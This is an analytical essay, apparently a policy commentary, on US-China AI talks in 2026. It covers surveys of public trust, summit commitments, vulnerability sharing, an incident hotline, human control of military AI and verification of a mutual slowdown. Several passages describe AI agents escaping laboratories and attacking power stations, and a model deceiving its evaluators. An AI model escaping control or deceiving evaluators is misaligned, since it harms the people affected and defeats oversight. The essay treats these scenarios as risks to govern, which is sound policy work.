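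Some criticism of AI is possible in China. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds members of the Chinese elite complaining about exaggerated promises, badly coordinated deployment, lost jobs and safety. Most of these complaints are about whether AI is worth the money. The critics mostly question how China uses AI rather than its right to pursue the technology.

The government's actions can reveal worries that it doesn't publicize. Rapley reports that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses from AI, a danger missing from Chen's list. An unpublished order to stop training a model would likewise be much better evidence of official fear than another speech about human control, but outsiders would have trouble finding out about it.

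### What surveys show

Surveys consistently find that people in China like AI, and ordinary people have less reason than officials to defend a policy. Thorbecke (2025), in *Chinese Voices Have Started to Question the Hype Around AI*, notes that China has the world's highest share of people who think AI tools have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put that share at 83%, compared with 80% in Indonesia and 39% in the United States. The figures came from an online Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries in spring 2024, which asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence".

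The public relations company Edelman found a similar gap in its 2025 Trust Barometer, an online survey of about 1,150 people in each of 28 countries. In China 72% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

Gaps of 40 percentage points are too large to be explained by sampling alone, but the Chinese figures are probably too high. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people are the most likely to use AI at work and to have benefited from new technology.

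Respondents may also be cautious. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*. When they asked people in China directly, more than 90% said they supported the Party. In a list experiment, where respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones, support fell to between 50% and 70%. A question about translation apps is much less sensitive than one about the Party, so the effect on AI surveys is presumably smaller. But developing AI is a national strategy, and some people may treat a question about it as a question about the government. Foreign organisations also need official permission to run social surveys in China, which discourages them from asking sensitive questions.

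The bigger problem is that Ipsos asked about products and services, and Edelman about trust. Somebody can find a chatbot useful, trust the company that makes it and still think a future system might escape control, as many Anthropic employees do. These results therefore can't show whether Chinese people fear a takeover less than Americans do. A survey could ask people in both countries how likely they think AI is to escape human control, and whether their government could stop it if it did. Answers to the second question would also show how many people in China share the belief Kuo describes.

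## What the two governments could agree on

Two governments can cooperate against a danger even if they rank it differently, as long as one side's failure could hurt the other and the precautions give neither an advantage. Much of Chen's list doesn't meet these conditions. The United States won't help China suppress criticism of the Communist Party, and it would have to give up part of its lead to end the monopoly he complains about. Each country also gains from stealing the other's secrets.

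Some AI dangers threaten both countries. Criminals with a capable enough model could attack banks in either one, an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach computers in Shanghai, and either army could start a war by acting on an AI system's mistake. Both governments therefore have a reason to share warnings about software flaws, report AI incidents to each other and keep people in charge of military decisions. The danger of an AI takeover is also a reason to slow down together, but both would have to give up much more to do that.

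### What the leaders announced

The talks on AI grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House hadn't formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

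*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first round of talks took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice) (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, so Trump had at best simplified China's position.

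The summit produced two written commitments on AI. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together, and they differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI". This could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition there would have been no "super intelligence incidents" to report in 2026.

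On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down AI and should not work on it with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define the term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting he opposed global rules that could hold AI back. A day later, Bessent described an understanding on military AI.

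| What the leaders agreed | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May: talks between the governments | Oral, from Trump and Bessent | Foreign ministry statement, published on the government's website |
| September: AI dialogue and incident channel | Written, in a White House fact sheet | Written, in a list of eight outcomes |
| November: "minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of the meeting | Xinhua's report doesn't mention guardrails. It has Xi calling for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control |
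| November: humans involved in military decisions | Oral, from Bessent | Not in Xinhua's report |

Only the September commitments appear in both governments' written texts, and they set no rules for building or using AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting, doesn't mention the new dialogue or the channel, although the next round of talks was due that month.

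### Sharing software flaws

Companies and governments in both countries depend on some of the same programs, such as the Linux operating system, so a flaw in one of these programs endangers both countries. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary published before the May summit, argues that models such as Mythos have strengthened the shared interest in fixing such flaws. These models have found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon do the same. If the two governments shared warnings, China would learn of flaws found by tools it isn't allowed to use, and the United States would learn of flaws that Chinese researchers find first.

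Sharing a warning about a security flaw is risky because the recipient can use it to break into any machine that hasn't been fixed, and to learn something about how good the sender's tools are. Both governments also keep some flaws secret for their own spying, so neither would share everything it knows.

Researchers usually limit this risk by telling only the software's maker, as Calif did when it found the flaw in WeChat. That works less well between these two countries, because China's two-day reporting rule could let state hackers learn of a flaw weeks before users get the fix. Publishing a fix also gives information away, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then target people who haven't updated.

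The safest arrangement would probably be for both governments to wait until a repair is ready, then press their banks and power stations to install it at the same time. They would get no early warning, but neither would reveal a secret flaw that the other could use as a weapon.

The recipient can easily test whether a reported flaw is real. Telling what the other side has kept back is much harder, but a government can compare the number of flaws reported with the number it would expect. Suppose American teams find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and experience suggests that Chinese teams with similar tools would find about 40 of them. If China reports only two, it may be hiding the rest. It may also have weaker tools or have been looking at other software, so the US would have reason to ask about the gap but not enough evidence to accuse China of hiding flaws.

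Governments could avoid much of this by sharing methods instead of details of flaws. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries skip formal negotiations and begin with a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva talks stalled without that combination. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would stay off the agenda.

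Thorbecke argues for a similar separation in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (10 September 2026). She says neither government should trade tariff truces or chips for safety promises. That way, a quarrel over soybeans can't end the safety talks. But the rule suits Washington better than Beijing, since it keeps the restrictions that Chen calls a danger in themselves out of the talks. Thorbecke notes that a social media account linked to Chinese state television had already warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China.

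### Reporting AI incidents

The two governments could use the new channel to warn each other when an AI agent escapes. If an agent from an American laboratory began breaking into Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might retaliate. A quick message that the agent had escaped, with instructions for blocking it, could prevent that. American officials would want the same warning about a Chinese agent. The channel is the only one of the four measures that both governments have promised in writing.

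The two governments haven't published terms for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. One possible model is an international convention on nuclear accidents, which was adopted in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, and which both countries have joined. It requires a state to warn others when an accident could spread dangerous radioactive material across a border. The equivalent for AI might be a warning when a developer can't stop an agent that is operating on outside computers.

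That rule would leave out a model that deceives its evaluators but never leaves the lab. Researchers who fear a takeover would want to know about it before it can do damage elsewhere. Governments are less likely to report it, because a useful report would describe an unreleased system to their main competitor.

Even a report about an escaped agent would be embarrassing and have to include some technical details. The government would also need to hear about the escape from the company first. OpenAI didn't tell Australia about a June intrusion until September, so companies can't be relied on to report incidents quickly without a legal duty.

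A serious escape would be hard to hide because the victims would have their own records of the attack, but nobody abroad could check what happened inside a laboratory. Outside evaluators at some American companies might notice a cover-up there, but Chinese companies have no such permanent monitors. Publishing more test results would help a little. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI report that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year.

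A hotline also helps only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. During the Cold War, American and Soviet hotline operators sent each other test messages every hour, so they at least knew that the line worked and that somebody was at the other end.

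### Human control of military decisions

Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's fuller remarks, which contain two rather different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, the broader promise would rule out the automatic guns on both countries' warships, which can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The narrower one allows them but doesn't define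 "major". It might therefore also allow a thousand small drones to each make a minor decision, even though those decisions could together start a war.

Both sides would gain some protection against a war that nobody chose. The side with weaker military AI would also have less reason to fear that its rival will hand decisions to machines to gain speed. The promise was easy to make partly because neither side had to reveal anything. To prove it was keeping the promise, an army would have to show how its weapons choose targets and when an officer can intervene, and armies guard those secrets closely.

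Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell a drone that waits for approval from one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Records of a strike could show who approved it, if the army that carried it out handed them over. Approval can also give an officer very little control over the decision, for example when there are only twenty seconds to accept each target the software suggests.

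In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding Bessent described covers far more weapons, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks doesn't mention any understanding on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

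Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but it is hard to hold Xi to a promise that only an American official has described. The two militaries could include the promise in the memorandum on crisis communication that they agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions that memorandum but doesn't connect it with AI.

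### Who the "human" in human control is

Xi's demand that AI stay under human control could mean at least three things:

- Control by operators: the people who build or use a system can correct it and switch it off.
- Control by the state: officials can order a company to change or withdraw a system, whatever its operators want.
- Control by the Party: AI serves the Communist Party's rule and doesn't undermine its ideology.

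An agent that ignores its user, its developer and the Party fails all three tests, so Hubinger and Chen could both support a rule against it. They disagree about other cases. A chatbot that accurately explains the 1989 killings in Beijing to a Chinese student does what its user asked, and its developer could switch it off at any time, but it is outside the Party's control. A censored chatbot that refuses to answer satisfies the Party but leaves the user with less control.

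The difference between state and Party is especially small in the Chinese military, because the People's Liberation Army is formally the Party's army. So a Chinese promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is also a promise to keep the Party in charge of them. That wouldn't bother American negotiators much, since they want someone to be able to stop an accidental attack, and the Party's generals could.

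Americans also disagree about control. When Trump calls the Department of Justice his guardrail, he is relying on the state's power over companies, but prosecutors can do little about an AI agent that has already escaped. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether a company may refuse certain government uses of its model.

Negotiators often use ambiguous words to reach an agreement they couldn't otherwise get, but one side may later use a shared principle to justify something the other never accepted. For example, China could cite "human control" to defend political censorship. The two governments could avoid this by writing a joint text that describes the ability it requires, such as stopping an AI agent within a certain time, and leaves out political content.

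### A mutual slowdown

The United States has the clearer reason to want both countries to slow down, because American companies could then spend longer on safety without losing their lead. China would be safer from an American accident. But a slowdown that preserved the American lead would keep China in the inferior position Chen complains about, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

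The two governments would need to agree on what to limit before they could set any limits. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) included a prediction that the first round would deal with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The definition would matter because one based on computing power might mostly affect American companies, while one based on test results would depend on who ran the tests.

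Each country would have to reveal where its large data centres are, how many advanced chips they contain and roughly what those chips are doing. Part of this is easy to check. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses around 150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city, and inspectors could compare its power use with the declared work. A cluster of a thousand chips would be harder to detect, because it uses about 1.5 megawatts and fits into an ordinary commercial building.

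Researchers can make important discoveries on a small cluster and then use them to get more out of a large one. Counting chips would therefore miss much of the progress that worries Amodei, who wants to limit how far AI improves its successors. To check compliance with such a limit, inspectors would need to see experiments and code inside the laboratories, which each government would regard as giving the other a chance to steal them. Companies could reduce the risk of theft by letting inspectors run agreed tests on the developer's own computers without copying the model, but the inspectors would still have to trust that the developer had shown them its most capable model.

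Neither government is offering any of this. Trump objects to opening up while the US is ahead, and that objection applies even more to inspections than to talks. He has preferred to leave safety to American companies, and in early October he announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six of them, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Rapley reported that Beijing doesn't intend to slow down either. In his published remarks in Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on security risks but didn't mention the speed of AI development.

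Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Times had reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators expected tighter controls and thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. The new restrictions probably made it easier for these commentators to argue that safety talks and containing China go together.

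### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Thorbecke hopes that shared warnings about present threats will create "an opening for the harder debates". Her column of 10 September better explains how this could work. She wants each side to see enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion is no longer an excuse for recklessness, though she doesn't expect them to trust each other. She quotes Sheehan's warning that without such visibility, leaders "will understandably assume the worst".

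This is plausible because officials who have handled a small incident together will know whom to call about a large one, and will have had to agree on some terms. Scholars at Fudan University likewise valued the leaders' meeting for sustained dialogue and a shared understanding of bottom lines, and didn't expect immediate breakthroughs.

But experts have already begun the harder debates without waiting for easier agreements. Thorbecke counts a dozen unofficial discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* says that such talks have covered loss of control as well as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. The experts can discuss these subjects because, unlike governments, they don't have to give anything up. Practice in exchanging warnings may not make governments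 more willing to accept inspectors.

A small agreement can also take the place of a larger one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did a lot of good by keeping radioactive material out of the air, but the public fear of fallout that had helped bring it about faded once the tests moved underground. The Americans and Soviets went on testing there for decades. Diplomats didn't finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

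An incident channel could have the same effect. Trump and Xi can point to it when people ask what they are doing about AI, and a working phone line might make a fast race feel safer than it is. Their record since September only weakly supports Thorbecke's view. They talked about AI again within two months and, by Bessent's account, went further on weapons, but they published no new joint commitment.

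Her proposal would be stronger if it began with incident reports instead of software flaws. A report about an escaped agent would have to cover what the agent was told to do, what it did instead and why nobody stopped it. Both governments would need to know this to judge whether a slowdown was necessary.
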